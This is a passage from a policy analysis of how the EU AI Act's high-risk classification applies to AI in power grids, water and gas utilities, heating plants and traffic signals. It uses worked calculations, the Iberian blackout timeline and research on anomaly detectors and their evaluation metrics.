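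Suppose one company's AI schedules 500,000 home car chargers of 7 kilowatts each, and a faulty price forecast makes them all start at once. Demand would jump by 3.5 gigawatts, which could exceed the fastest reserve that the continental European grid keeps for sudden imbalances, about 3 gigawatts. This could happen even though the scheduler has no protective purpose and every charger works correctly.

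The company could be a critical entity, because the EU's list of essential electricity services includes demand response and aggregation. But Article 6(1a) would exclude its software because it is an optimiser, unless a court accepted under Article 6(1b) that the failure would endanger health and safety. A court might hesitate, because the danger depends on how the rest of the grid responds.

The researchers have the better argument about the risk, but the high-risk duties may be the wrong remedy, because they apply to one provider's system at a time and the danger comes from many devices acting together. A rule limiting how fast a large group of chargers can start would address that danger more directly, whatever software controls them.

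The Florence School of Regulation also notes that the AI Act contains no rules on compensation. The amended Product Liability Directive covers defective software, but not every kind of harm. Even if an AI system is classified as high-risk, a network company whose grid it damages may have to rely on national law, which differs between Member States.

### Seconds to react: the Iberian blackout

Much of the case for excluding advisory tools depends on the person who reviews their output. DIHK, the association of German chambers of commerce, argues that AI under human oversight should generally not be high-risk. That argument assumes the reviewer has enough time and information to correct a mistake.

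The blackout of 28 April 2025 in Spain and Portugal is a good test of that assumption. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) summarises the findings of a panel of 49 experts, who identified many interacting causes, none of them AI. The main timings come from ENTSO-E's media briefing *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) and from Modern Power Systems' account of the panel's earlier factual report.

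| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | Power, voltage and frequency swing back and forth, mainly in Spain and Portugal |
| 12:19–12:22 | A slower swing affects the wider continental grid |
| 12:32:00 | The swings have stopped, and voltage on the 400-kilovolt grid is below 420 kilovolts |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 megawatts of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnect near Badajoz |
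| 12:33:17 | A further 928 megawatts disconnect in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects and the system collapses |

After the swings began, operators reconnected ten 400-kilovolt lines and reduced exports to France, as Bialek describes. They also switched off some shunt reactors. These measures damped the swings but raised the voltage, because lines that carry less current absorb less reactive power and the disconnected reactors absorbed none.

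Many Spanish wind and solar plants then made the problem worse. Under Spanish rules, they absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage, so they absorbed less when their output fell. In the 48 seconds after 12:32:00, large plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, calculate that this changed the reactive power balance by about 100 megavars. The transformer near Granada had been absorbing 165 megavars, so its disconnection pushed the voltage up further. Other plants disconnected to protect themselves, and each disconnection further reduced the grid's absorption of reactive power.

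Only 22 seconds passed between the disconnection near Granada and the loss of synchronism. Spanish operators switch shunt reactors by hand. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use, and the operators could not connect the rest in time. According to the final report, as cited by Albustami and Taha, manual control was too slow to limit the voltage rise in the last 38 seconds, and only fast automatic equipment could have done so.

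A perfect AI warning at 12:32:57 would therefore have given the operators 22 seconds to read it, decide and switch the reactors. That is hardly enough time for a person to act on a recommendation, or to correct it if it is wrong. A warning ten minutes earlier might have helped, but only if the AI and the operators had the right data.

Operators might not have had the information they needed. When the transformer near Granada disconnected, the transmission voltage beside it was 417.9 kilovolts, well below Spain's upper limit of 435. The protection had reacted to the voltage on the transformer's lower-voltage side. A detector that monitored only the transmission grid would have found nothing out of range, and an operator checking its output on the same screens would have found nothing either. pv magazine reported that operators also had no real-time view of the gap between the reactive power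 the grid needed and what generators supplied.

More time does not always solve the problem either. Gouverneur (2025), in *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*, recounts that a generating unit in Andalusia became unavailable the evening before the blackout. Another unit replaced it overnight. Staff at the Spanish operator had hours to decide whether they needed a replacement for the rest of the day, and after security assessments in the morning they decided they did not. In Bialek's judgement, too few of the plants that could control voltage dynamically were running, especially in the south.

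The response to the swings raises a similar difficulty. French and Spanish operators followed their common protocol, which achieved its purpose. If an AI adviser had recommended the same steps, the operators would probably have approved them. Human reviewers are much better at catching advice that looks strange than at catching a mistake they would also make.

Some remedies are better than warning a person faster. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) reports that the panel recommended suitable alarm settings and a detailed study of automatic switching for reactors. Albustami and Taha propose a tool that uses a physical model of the grid to calculate whether the next disturbance could set off a chain of disconnections. In simulations on four test grids and a larger one with 2,000 nodes, it flagged every event that caused a second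 disconnection within the time the protection takes to react. It also identifies plants whose data is too poor to conclude that they are safe. An AI detector that identified inadequate data in the same way would be much easier to supervise than one that always produced a confident score.

### Why most alarms can be false

A detector that could have warned the operators before 12:32 would have to run continuously. Because dangerous events are rare, even a low error rate would then produce many false alarms.

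Suppose a detector checks the grid once a minute, which comes to 525,600 checks a year. If it raises a false alarm in 0.1% of them, operators get about 526 false alarms a year. Suppose also that five real events occur and the detector catches all of them. The share of alarms that are real is

5 / (5 + 526) ≈ 0.9%

A supplier could truthfully advertise a detector that catches every event and has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, even though more than 99 out of 100 alarms in the control room would be false. To make half of the alarms real, the supplier would have to cut the false-positive rate about a hundredfold, to roughly one in 105,000 checks.

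The calculation is somewhat pessimistic, because false alarms tend to cluster. A faulty sensor may trigger ten in a row, which operators would treat as a single episode. If all the false alarms came in groups of ten, there would be about 53 episodes a year, and about 9% of all episodes would be real.

A supplier could also require three abnormal checks in a row before the alarm sounds. This filters out brief errors but adds two minutes of delay, and the Iberian grid went from apparently calm to total collapse in 84 seconds. Even a detector that sounded on the first abnormal check could miss the decisive 22 seconds between the disconnection near Granada and the loss of synchronism, because they could fall between two checks. The supplier could also raise the alarm threshold, but the detector would then usually miss more real events.

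Operators who have investigated hundreds of false alarms are likely to dismiss the next one. But when a tool is nearly always right, people start to accept its output without checking, which psychologists call automation bias. This bias may also lead operators who trust a detector to take the absence of an alarm as evidence that the grid is safe.

Article 14 of the AI Act addresses this problem for high-risk systems. Providers must design and supply these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits and stay aware of automation bias. That makes DIHK's argument partly circular. If having an operator took a tool out of the high-risk class, its provider would no longer have the duty meant to make the operator's oversight effective.

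Human review works best when the operator has time to think, data that does not come from the AI, and few enough alarms to investigate each one. A planner using a demand forecast often has all three, but an operator facing a fast voltage rise may have none. The Commission's final guidelines would be more convincing if they relied on these conditions rather than on the claim that a tool "enriches" decisions.

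### AI that switches the grid itself

If people are too slow, software could control the grid directly. Such a controller would very probably be high-risk if a critical entity used it to keep lines from overloading, since preventing damage to lines is a safety function. So far researchers have tested such controllers mostly in simulation, often through Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), a series of contests started by the French transmission operator RTE. An AI agent must keep a simulated grid running, mainly by reconnecting substations before overloaded lines disconnect.

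The 2020 robustness contest added an opponent that disconnected heavily loaded lines at random. The test consisted of 24 simulated weeks with a decision every five minutes, according to *Think Twice, Act Once* (2025). A team from the technology company Baidu won without expertise in power systems. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021) credits the best agents with long, successful sequences of actions under strong disturbances, but envisages AI assistants for operators rather than a fully autonomous system. *Managing power grids through topology actions* (2023) reports tests of several agents on the same 24 weeks, with thirty random variations, in which some agents completed only a handful of the weeks.

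The 2021 contest tested whether agents could detect when they needed help. An agent could raise an alarm if it predicted that it would fail, and it scored points if the alarm came in good time before a collapse. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each agent had a limited "attention budget", so it could not raise alarms constantly. This is also a sensible way to test advisory AI, because it penalises missed failures and limits the demands on the operator.

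The 2022 contest used a larger grid, with 118 substations, 186 lines and more than 70,000 possible switching actions. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) reports results on it for several earlier agents. Doing nothing scores 0, and completing every simulated week scores 80. The best earlier agent averaged 41.3, with a median survival time of 1,232 steps, a little over four days out of seven. Learning gave it only a small advantage over a simple search, since a greedy agent, which picks whatever action looks best at each step, averaged 37.9 and lasted about three and a half days.

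These scores do not predict how often AI would black out a real grid. The contest weeks are deliberately hard, and an agent that does nothing typically fails within about 19 hours. *RL2Grid* (2025) points out that scores are also hard to compare between years because each contest used different data. This benchmark offers more uniform tasks and extends each run from a week to about a month.

More recent agents are better able to look ahead. The team that came third in 2021 won in 2022 with a method based on AlphaZero, a game-playing system that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) continues in that direction. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) combines switching with changes to power plants' output, and tests possible actions by simulating their consequences. Looking ahead helps only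 to the extent that the simulation is accurate. If the simulation leaves out how a plant's protection reacts to high voltage, the agent can choose an action that works in every simulated future but fails on the real grid.

The same problem arises when the grid differs from the one in the training data, as it does whenever operators take a line out for maintenance or split a substation. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) studies controllers that represent the grid as a network of connected parts, so that they can adapt to other configurations. This addresses changes in layout, but not kinds of failure that were missing from the training data.

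The Iberian blackout was such a failure. The L2RPN tasks centre on overloaded lines, and the agent makes one decision every five minutes. The final phase of the blackout, from 12:32:00 to the collapse, would fit inside a single step. A controller could complete every simulated week without being exposed to a fast rise in voltage. A supplier could use a high benchmark score as evidence of how the controller handles overloads, but would need separate tests for voltage.

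Operators also need to understand what a controller is doing. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* says that learned controllers can perform well on these benchmarks, but that making their recommendations auditable by the people responsible for the grid is a separate challenge. An operator can check a proposal to split a substation if the AI shows which line the split relieves and how the power will flow afterwards. If the AI gives only a score, the operator has to trust the proposal or repeat the analysis.

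Access to real grid data would make the tests more realistic. On 17 July 2026 the Commission proposed that network operators set up a voluntary framework for sharing such data, including to develop and test new tools, as the Florence School of Regulation explains. But real operating records contain very few blackouts, so developers will still have to simulate the emergencies in which a controller matters most.

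## Water, gas and heating: AI that reads pressure and process sensors

Water operators usually have more time to respond than grid operators because tanks and reservoirs hold hours of supply. But their mistakes can also stay hidden for longer than those that cause a blackout, because contaminated water may look and taste normal. People can drink it for days before a doctor suspects the tap water. Operators therefore depend on sensors to know that the water is safe, and they increasingly use AI to interpret the readings.

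### What goes wrong in a water system

The example pump unit guards against pressure surges, which can burst a main. Low pressure is harder to notice. Many old mains leak a little, and while the pressure inside is higher than outside, they only lose water. If the pressure inside falls below that of the wet soil around the pipe, the main draws in groundwater through the cracks, along with anything that has leaked from a nearby sewer.

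High ground is most exposed, because water loses about 1 bar of pressure for every 10 metres it climbs. If a pumping station delivers water at 3 bar, a street 25 metres above it gets about 0.5 bar. If the station's pressure drops to 2.3 bar, the pressure in the pipe under that street falls to about 0.2 bar below atmospheric, although customers near the station might not notice any change.

Treatment plants can also get the chemistry wrong. They add a coagulant, which makes fine particles clump together so that filters can catch them, and a disinfectant, usually chlorine. Too little of either can let germs through, and too much chlorine or fluoride is harmful. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) simulated a fluoridation process in which an intruder manipulated both the controls and the sensor readings undetected. It also surveyed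 real incidents and found that manual intervention had so far prevented contamination. That is a reason to keep some manual checks, such as laboratory tests of water samples collected by a technician, which don't depend on the plant's sensors or network.

### Where water companies use AI

Chemical dosing is one of the more advanced uses. At the drinking-water plant in Drayton Valley, Canada, an AI agent sets the coagulant dose itself, within limits that operators manage. In *Drayton Valley Coagulant Dosing Agent*, the supplier, RL Core, reports a 13% cut in chemical use.

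Other plants leave the decision to their staff. *Development and deployment of data driven optimization models* describes a model in Tucson, Arizona, that recommended how much air to pump into wastewater. Operators followed its advice 65% of the time between April 2022 and July 2024. The developers have since deployed 14 more models at eight wastewater and drinking-water plants, covering 22 dosing parameters. At a plant in Pima County, also in Arizona, operators follow a model's chlorine dose recommendations nearly 100% of the time. Wastewater Digest's *Operators are building trust in machine learning recommendations at wastewater plants* reports that the plant now uses 49% less disinfectant and has complied fully with its permit.

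These savings come partly from reducing a safety margin. The old dose used more chlorine than necessary, which protected against a bad sensor or a sudden change in the water. With a smaller margin, the model's errors matter more. An acceptance rate near 100% could mean that the advice is excellent or that operators have stopped checking it. The clean permit record suggests that the advice is good, but it is little evidence that anyone would notice a rare bad recommendation.

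A dosing optimiser has no protective purpose, so under the amended AI Act its status depends mainly on whether its failure would endanger health. Fixed limits on the dose help, but a dose that suits clear river water can be far too low after a storm. The risk also depends on the plant's filters. Drayton Valley uses ultrafiltration membranes, which hold back bacteria and parasites, so too little coagulant there would probably clog the membranes before it harmed anyone. A plant with sand filters depends much more on the right dose. A supplier that sells the same optimiser to both kinds of plant should classify it based on the risk at plants with sand filters.

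The European Commission's draft guidelines also include wastewater plants in the water sector. The draft takes "supply of water" to include collecting, treating and disposing of wastewater, because the EU's list of essential services does.

AI also monitors pipes. Wastewater Digest's *Can AI help water utilities get ahead of a growing infrastructure problem?* describes how DC Water, Washington's utility, combines its control-system data with more than 160 connected sensors in a live model of its distribution network. SERDP-ESTCP, a US military research programme, has a project that puts underwater microphones in hydrants and uses machine learning to locate leaks and pressure transients. The monitoring company Samotics worked with two British utilities, Yorkshire Water and Southern Water, on a system for rising mains, the pipes through which pumps push water uphill. *New technology for earlier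 detection of bursts in rising water mains* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the system detects a burst from the pump's electrical signature. The buried pipe therefore needs no sensor.

The European Commission planned to publish an action plan on digitalising the water sector in the last quarter of 2026. EurEau, the association of European water services, responded that reliability, safety, security and continuity of supply must remain the primary objectives.

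### How a wrong output could reach people

One of the European Commission's two examples of high-risk AI in the water sector is an AI system used as a pressure sensor in a pressure monitoring system. The Commission doesn't describe the technology, but a model could estimate the pressure in streets that have no gauge. IAHR's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that utilities typically measure flow where water enters and leaves a district, but measure pressure at only a few points.

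Suppose a model estimates the pressure for the street on the hill, and a repair crew leaves a valve half shut. Its training data included no such situation, so it reports 0.5 bar when the true pressure is below atmospheric. The control system starts a booster pump at 0.3 bar, so the pump stays off and the control room gets no alarm. Groundwater enters the main through a crack. The chlorine in the water kills some of the germs, but enough dirt will use it up, and households further along then drink water containing the germs that survived.

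Most pressure readings that are too high would harm nobody, because harm also requires a cracked pipe, contaminated soil and too little chlorine. But the alarm relies on the same wrong reading, so the operators have no reason to check. An ordinary gauge in the street would reveal the error. A reading that is too low can also be dangerous, because the pumps speed up and may burst the weakest pipe, which then lowers the pressure elsewhere.

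The Commission's other example is an AI system that predicts sewer overflows affecting drinking water. In many cities rainwater and sewage share pipes, which overflow into a river after heavy rain. A waterworks downstream can close its intake and supply customers from storage until the polluted water has passed. If the overflow is 9 kilometres upstream and the river flows at half a metre per second, the operators have five hours to act.

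If the model misses the overflow, the intake stays open and the plant treats much dirtier water with a dose meant for clean water. Some parasites, such as *Cryptosporidium*, survive normal chlorination, so safety then depends on the filters. False alarms carry a smaller risk. Each one uses up stored water, so a waterworks that closes its intake too often could run short.

The overflow model only warns people, like the power-grid outage warning that the Commission excludes. The Commission takes the better approach in the water example, because operators probably won't close the intake in time without the prediction.

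The sewers and the waterworks may also belong to different companies. If only the waterworks is a critical entity, then on the Commission's reading the model would not be high-risk when the sewer company runs it and reports the result by telephone.

### How a learned detector raises an alarm

The AI pressure sensor and the overflow model each detect something specific, while other tools monitor a whole plant for anything unusual. Developers have few records of real accidents and attacks, so they usually train these broader tools only on data from normal operation. The model learns to predict the sensor readings, and the software raises an alarm if the actual readings differ from the prediction by more than a threshold.

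In the tank example from the start, the level sensor sticks at three metres while the pump keeps running. If the level is really rising by a centimetre a minute, a detector that calculates it from the pump and flow readings will predict 3.06 metres after six minutes. The sensor still reads 3.00, so a detector with a threshold of 5 centimetres raises an alarm.

Some detectors instead compress the readings from all the sensors into a few numbers and then try to reconstruct the originals. They become good at reconstructing familiar combinations of readings, so a large error suggests that a combination is new.

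Setting the threshold is a trade-off between false alarms and missed events. *PhaseNet++* (2026) places it at the 99th percentile of the scores on validation data. If those data contain only normal operation, about 1% of normal readings will trigger an alarm. A detector that scored the plant once a minute would then raise about 14 false alarms a day.

The method also has a more basic limitation, which is that it detects unfamiliar readings, and these are not always dangerous. The first heatwave of the year may trigger an alarm although the plant is working well. If a relief valve was already stuck when the developers collected the training data, the detector treats a stuck valve as normal.

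The same detector can pick up both a worn valve and an intruder's commands, because both disturb the process. The cybersecurity exclusion therefore covers it only if the provider sells it solely for finding intruders.

### Evidence from the SWaT testbed

Many tests of these detectors use data from SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a small working treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design that produces about five gallons (19 litres) of water a minute. *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* (2025) describes its six stages: raw water intake, chemical dosing, ultrafiltration, dechlorination, reverse osmosis, and distribution combined with filter cleaning.

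The plant has 25 sensors and 26 actuators, such as pumps and valves, according to *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (2025). The best-known dataset dates from 2015 and covers seven days of normal operation and four days with attacks. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) counts 41 attacks, from stealthy changes to aggressive manipulation of the equipment. *SRLR* (2025) reports that about 12% of the readings from the four days come from attacks. A real waterworks is under attack far less of the time, so a much larger share of its alarms would be false.

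Researchers usually summarise a detector's performance in one number, the F1 score. It combines precision, the share of flagged readings that really belong to an attack, with recall, the share of attack readings that the detector flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect detector scores 1, and a detector that is poor on either measure scores low.

*Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) shows how much results depend on data preparation. Its detector first scored only 0.27, with a precision of 0.16, so about five out of six flagged readings were false alarms. The main cause was drift in the sensors that monitor chemical dosing. Between the normal week and the attack period, their readings shifted by up to 18 times their normal spread because reagents ran low and probes became dirty. After the researchers removed those sensors from the data and corrected a numerical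 fault in the scaling, the score rose to 0.756.

Leaving out the dosing sensors is reasonable in an experiment but awkward at a waterworks, because the detector is then less likely to notice a wrong dose, which is one of the most direct ways to harm the people who drink the water. An operator would need to recalibrate the sensors regularly or train the detector to recognise drift. Seven days of training data are not enough for it to learn this, and they include no change of season.

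### Studies that hid attacks from detectors

Detectors that read sensor data are vulnerable because an intruder may be able to change the data. *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems* (2019) demonstrated this on SWaT, against a detector that used a neural network for sequences. According to the summary in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), the researchers hid real attacks by altering the readings from an average of 2.87 of the 12 sensors that the detector monitored.

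In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019) altered the readings of 4 of 82 sensors in data from WADI, a related testbed for water distribution. The detector's recall, the share of attack readings it flagged, fell from 0.68 to 0.12.

The study also found that playing back old, normal readings, supposedly a powerful way to conceal an attack, increased the number of alarms when the intruder controlled less than 95% of the readings. This happened because the old values no longer matched the real ones around them. A detector that has learned how pressure, flow and level depend on each other therefore makes crude deception harder.

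The more careful attacks still succeeded against three types of neural network and ran fast enough to work live on an industrial testbed. One version needed no knowledge of the particular detector, so keeping the model secret is weak protection. However, Erba and colleagues assumed the intruder was already inside the control network, and in one of their two scenarios the intruder could choose the most useful sensors to alter. Many real intruders would be limited to the sensors they could reach.

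Newer research covers a wider range of problems. *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack* deals with detectors that represent the sensors as a graph of connected points, but the anomalies in its tests were artificial bursts of noise, much simpler than the attacks in SWaT. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) compares eleven detectors on SWaT when the training data are contaminated, and recommends further tests in other plants and against stronger attacks. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, from October 2026, examines attacks that alter when the data arrive but leave every value unchanged.

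The most natural defence is to authenticate sensor signals. Erba and colleagues note that full authentication would eventually prevent manipulation at the process level, though it would somewhat impair normal operation. Authentication can prove that a reading is genuine, but the receiver also has to check that it is recent.

Intruders target water utilities, as they did in Monterrey in 2026, and the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to address adversarial inputs. The experiments suggest that a better model will not be enough. Operators should also receive at least one important measurement by a route that an intruder in the control network cannot tamper with, such as a separately wired gauge or a laboratory sample.

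### Why a high score can mean little

Even without an intruder, a published score may be a poor measure of how useful a detector is. Many researchers have used a scoring practice called point adjustment, which counts a whole attack as detected if the detector flags a single moment of it. The reasoning, as *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) explains, is that one alarm is enough for an operator to investigate and find the rest.

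That is a sensible description of how a control room works, but it distorts the arithmetic. Suppose a 1,000-minute record contains one 100-minute attack. A detector that raises alarms at random in 2% of minutes will, on average, raise 2 during the attack and 18 outside it.

| | Ordinary scoring | With point adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Attack minutes counted as detected | 2 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| False alarms | 18 | 18 |
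| Precision | 10% | 85% |
| Recall | 2% | 100% |
| F1 score | 0.03 | 0.92 |

The random detector has an 87% chance of flagging at least one minute of an attack this long. Point adjustment then counts all 100 minutes as correctly detected, while each false alarm still counts as one minute. In the control room, the same detector would raise a false alarm every 50 minutes on average, and the operators would soon switch it off.

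The problem also affects benchmark results. *Self-Supervised Time-Series Anomaly Detection Using Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024) reports Kim and colleagues' finding that random scores beat leading detectors on most benchmark datasets after point adjustment, although the random scores came last under ordinary scoring. In an illustration in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), point adjustment raises the F1 score of one set of predictions from 0.32 to 0.85.

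Point adjustment also ignores delay. An alarm in the last minute of a 100-minute attack earns the same credit as one in the first, even if a tank overflowed an hour earlier. One alternative in *Navigating the Metric Maze* gives credit only from the first correct alarm onwards, which rewards early detection. Another requires the detector to flag a minimum share of the attack, which reduces the credit for lucky hits. But it also penalises a detector that raises one prompt alarm and then stops, even though that alarm may be all an operator needs.

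The newer measures also have weaknesses. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested them on six benchmarks by comparing random detectors with the best real one. With a single run, none of the measures was easy to game. But when Lyu kept the best of several random runs, some scores rose steeply. Under one measure, the best of three runs came close to the best real detector on a quarter of the data series. Measures based on precision and recall were much less affected. Lyu recommends reporting a single run or disclosing the number of runs.

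A single score is of little use to a water company. The company should ask the supplier how many separate attacks or faults the detector caught, how long it took to raise each alarm, and how many false alarms a week it raised on normal data from the company's own plant. A detector with an F1 score of 0.92 could do worse on all of these than one with a modest score.

### Maintenance tools and patrol robots

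Some utilities use AI to look for slow deterioration instead of sudden anomalies. Trenchless Technology's *San Jose Water Tauts Leak Detection Program* describes how San Jose Water, in California, uses each pipe's age, material, soil, pressure and leak history to predict where leaks are likely. The utility can then decide where to place sensors and which pipes to maintain first.

The European Commission would exclude a comparable gas tool from the high-risk class. The tool in its example analyses a pipeline's operating data to predict maintenance needs. The Commission reasons that the tool does not directly control safety functions and that "existing safety systems remain independently operational". The Commission also excludes a road maintenance tool because it is only one precaution among several.

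These exclusions are difficult to reconcile with the draft's own list of six safety functions. The list includes detecting a need for maintenance or inspection, where neglect may directly lead to physical harm, and the Commission illustrates it with an AI system that detects worn parts. A gas pipeline seems to fit that description very well. The stress that gas pressure puts on the wall of a pipe is approximately

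σ = p × D / (2 × t)

where p is the pressure, D is the diameter and t is the thickness of the wall. For a pipe one metre across with a 16-millimetre wall, carrying gas at 80 bar, the stress is 250 megapascals. If corrosion thins a large area of the wall to 8 millimetres, the stress doubles to 500. A common grade of pipeline steel starts to stretch permanently at about 450.

Because the pressure in the pipe has not changed, a relief valve or pressure switch that works perfectly and independently will not react, and the pipe can still fail at its normal pressure. The Commission's reason is therefore persuasive only if the independent systems protect against the same danger as the maintenance tool.

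One possible distinction is between detecting existing damage, such as a thin patch, and forecasting when equipment such as a compressor will need servicing, which only helps with planning. The gas example relies on operating data, so the Commission may have had forecasting in mind. But the function in the draft covers detecting the need to "schedule" maintenance, which includes planning.

It matters more whether anyone would still inspect the pipe if the AI missed the problem. Corrosion at half a millimetre a year would take 16 years to remove 8 millimetres, so inspections every five years would give the operator three chances to find it, whatever the AI predicted. If the AI only adds inspections to that schedule, a missed prediction leaves the pipeline no less safe than it would be without the AI, and the exclusion makes sense. But much of the appeal of predictive maintenance is that companies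 can inspect less often. If the operator examines only the sections that the AI selects, an overlooked section may go unexamined until it breaks.

The Commission could resolve the conflict by limiting the exclusion to tools that supplement a fixed inspection schedule. Until it does, a supplier relying on the gas example should state in its instructions that customers must not use the tool to postpone or cancel safety inspections. Advertising savings from postponed or cancelled inspections would undermine the supplier's argument that the exclusion covers its tool.

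The Commission's only heating example is robots that patrol heating plants along fixed routes and stop at set checkpoints. It does not count them as safety components, arguing that they lack a safety function because they can only detect problems and cannot intervene. By that argument, the AI pressure sensor would not count either, since it only measures, and neither would most of the monitoring systems on the Commission's own list.

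A better reason to exclude the robot is that a plant normally can't rely on a patrol for protection. A robot that passes each checkpoint every two hours finds a new hot-water leak an hour late on average, and fixed sensors should have raised the alarm long before then. This reason holds only while the fixed sensors stay in place. If a plant removed its gas detectors because the robot carries one, the robot would have taken over a safety function, and its inability to close a valve would not be a reason to exclude it.

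## Traffic signals, and the separate rules for vehicles, trains and aircraft

Traffic signals already separate control from protection, as in the water main example. Timing software controls which traffic goes next, and a simpler device prevents conflicting green lights. Because that device is separate, adding AI to the timing software changes less than it might seem.

### How an adaptive signal works

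A conventional traffic signal repeats a fixed plan, while an adaptive one adjusts to the traffic. Wire loops under the road, radar or cameras detect vehicles, and software estimates the queue on each approach. The software then sets which approach gets the next green light and how long it lasts. A queue in one lane moves off at about one vehicle every two seconds, so twelve waiting cars need roughly 24 seconds. Cities have used adaptive signals for decades, mostly with traffic models that engineers wrote by hand. Newer controllers learn their timing from data.

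Inaccurate traffic estimates waste road capacity. If a camera system counts ten parked cars as a queue, the software gives their approach about 20 seconds of green that no vehicle uses. At 40 cycles an hour, a busy lane on another approach could lose capacity for 400 vehicles an hour.

The software works within limits set by engineers, who fix the minimum green, the length of the yellow and the pause between one green and the next. An independent circuit called a conflict monitor checks the power going to the lamps against a list of greens that may appear together. If two conflicting greens light up, the monitor overrides the controller within a fraction of a second and typically switches the junction to flashing yellow or turns the lamps off, so that drivers follow the priority signs. It works equally well whether the fault comes from a programming error, a bad prediction or an intruder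 in the timing software.

### Does the AI prevent collisions?

The European Commission lists AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights as high-risk, because it considers that such a system directly protects people, vehicles and the traffic management system. The Commission makes the stronger claim that a connected controller, which exchanges data with road users, prevents accidents such as collisions between crossing flows of traffic.

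The conflict monitor is there to prevent those collisions, so crossing flows would stay apart even if a city replaced the AI with a fixed timetable. The Commission also wants anyone classifying a system to consider its backups, which makes the collision risk a weak reason for classifying the connected controller as a safety component. But the Commission gives other reasons, including gridlock, blocked ambulances and more accidents at busy junctions, and a working conflict monitor prevents none of these.

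Tail-end crashes are a good example. The distance a car needs to stop is

d = v × t + v² / (2 × a)

where v is its speed, t is the driver's reaction time and a is the braking rate. At 50 kilometres an hour, with a reaction time of one second and moderate braking of 3 metres per second squared, the distance is about 46 metres. During a three-second yellow the car covers only 42. A driver who is 44 metres away when the light changes can neither stop comfortably nor reach the junction before red. If that driver brakes hard and the one behind keeps going, they collide, although every lamp has worked correctly.

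An AI that shortens the signal cycle from 90 seconds to 60 raises the number of changes to yellow from 40 an hour to 60, so drivers have to choose between braking and continuing 50% more often. Engineers can reduce the problem by lengthening the yellow. The AI can also help by holding the green until no vehicle is in the stretch of road where that choice is difficult. If the supplier advertises this feature as accident prevention, the controller has a safety function in its own right.

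Queues can also cause crashes some distance from the signals. Sixty cars at seven metres each form a line 420 metres long, which may reach back from a slip road onto a motorway. An extra 40 seconds at each of five junctions delays an ambulance by more than three minutes. Many cities let emergency vehicles override the normal signal timing, but this helps little if the cars ahead have no room to move.

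Pedestrians can be at risk even without a queue. Someone walking at 1.2 metres per second crosses a 12-metre road in ten seconds. A slower person, walking at 0.8 metres per second, covers eight metres in that time. If a camera system that extends the crossing time for slow walkers fails to detect the slower person, the waiting cars get a green light while that person is still four metres from the kerb. The conflict monitor allows this because the pedestrian light has already turned red.

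The Commission is therefore right to treat many of these controllers as high-risk, but its argument about crossing traffic is weak. A controller that only shortens journeys has no protective purpose, so its status depends on whether its failure would endanger health and safety under Article 6(1b). Delaying commuters does not meet that test, though causing a motorway queue or blocking an ambulance route may.

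Suppliers can influence the classification through design. A controller with free control of a whole district can do much more damage than one that can shift only a few seconds of green between approaches and has a cap on the longest red, a queue detector on the slip road and a separate override for ambulances. As with dosing software for water plants, a supplier that sells to any city should still classify its product based on the most dangerous sites where it could be used.

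Even so, the rule may cover few city streets. As the European Commission reads it, the operator must be a road authority or a provider of intelligent transport services that its government has identified as critical. The underlying list of essential services excludes public bodies for which traffic management is a non-essential part of their general activity. A national road authority clearly qualifies, but a town council that runs schools and parks as well as traffic lights might not. That would be odd, since towns have most of the junctions where pedestrians and cars share the road.

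### Bridges, locks, priority and translation

The Commission's other road examples vary in how well they fit its own test of whether the AI directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure.

AI that recognises heavy objects on weak bridges and quaysides best fits the definition of a safety component. The bridge can operate without it, and its only purpose is to prevent a collapse. The European Commission compares it to an emergency button. How well it protects the bridge depends on where the detector is placed. A lorry travelling at 50 kilometres an hour needs roughly 46 metres to stop, like the car in the earlier calculation, and often more when overloaded, so a camera at the edge of the bridge would detect it too late to keep it off.

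The system that links water levels to lock management is harder to classify. In a flood it could close a lock and the low road beside it, which is direct protection. But the Commission defines road traffic as surface roads "excluding waterways", and a lock is part of a waterway. The Commission connects the example to road traffic by describing road infrastructure that depends on the traffic management system. That description fits a road tunnel beside a canal, but if a waterways authority runs the lock to protect boats and fields, the example has little to do with road traffic.

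The connected controller can give some road users priority and tell drivers how long a light will stay red. Priority for buses mainly improves efficiency, while priority for ambulances can save lives. The countdown can be dangerous because an adaptive controller may change its plan when another vehicle arrives, and a driver told to expect green in three seconds may start rolling towards a light that stays red. This is a much better reason for caution than the risk of simultaneous greens for crossing traffic, because the conflict monitor controls the lamps but not the countdown on drivers' dashboards.

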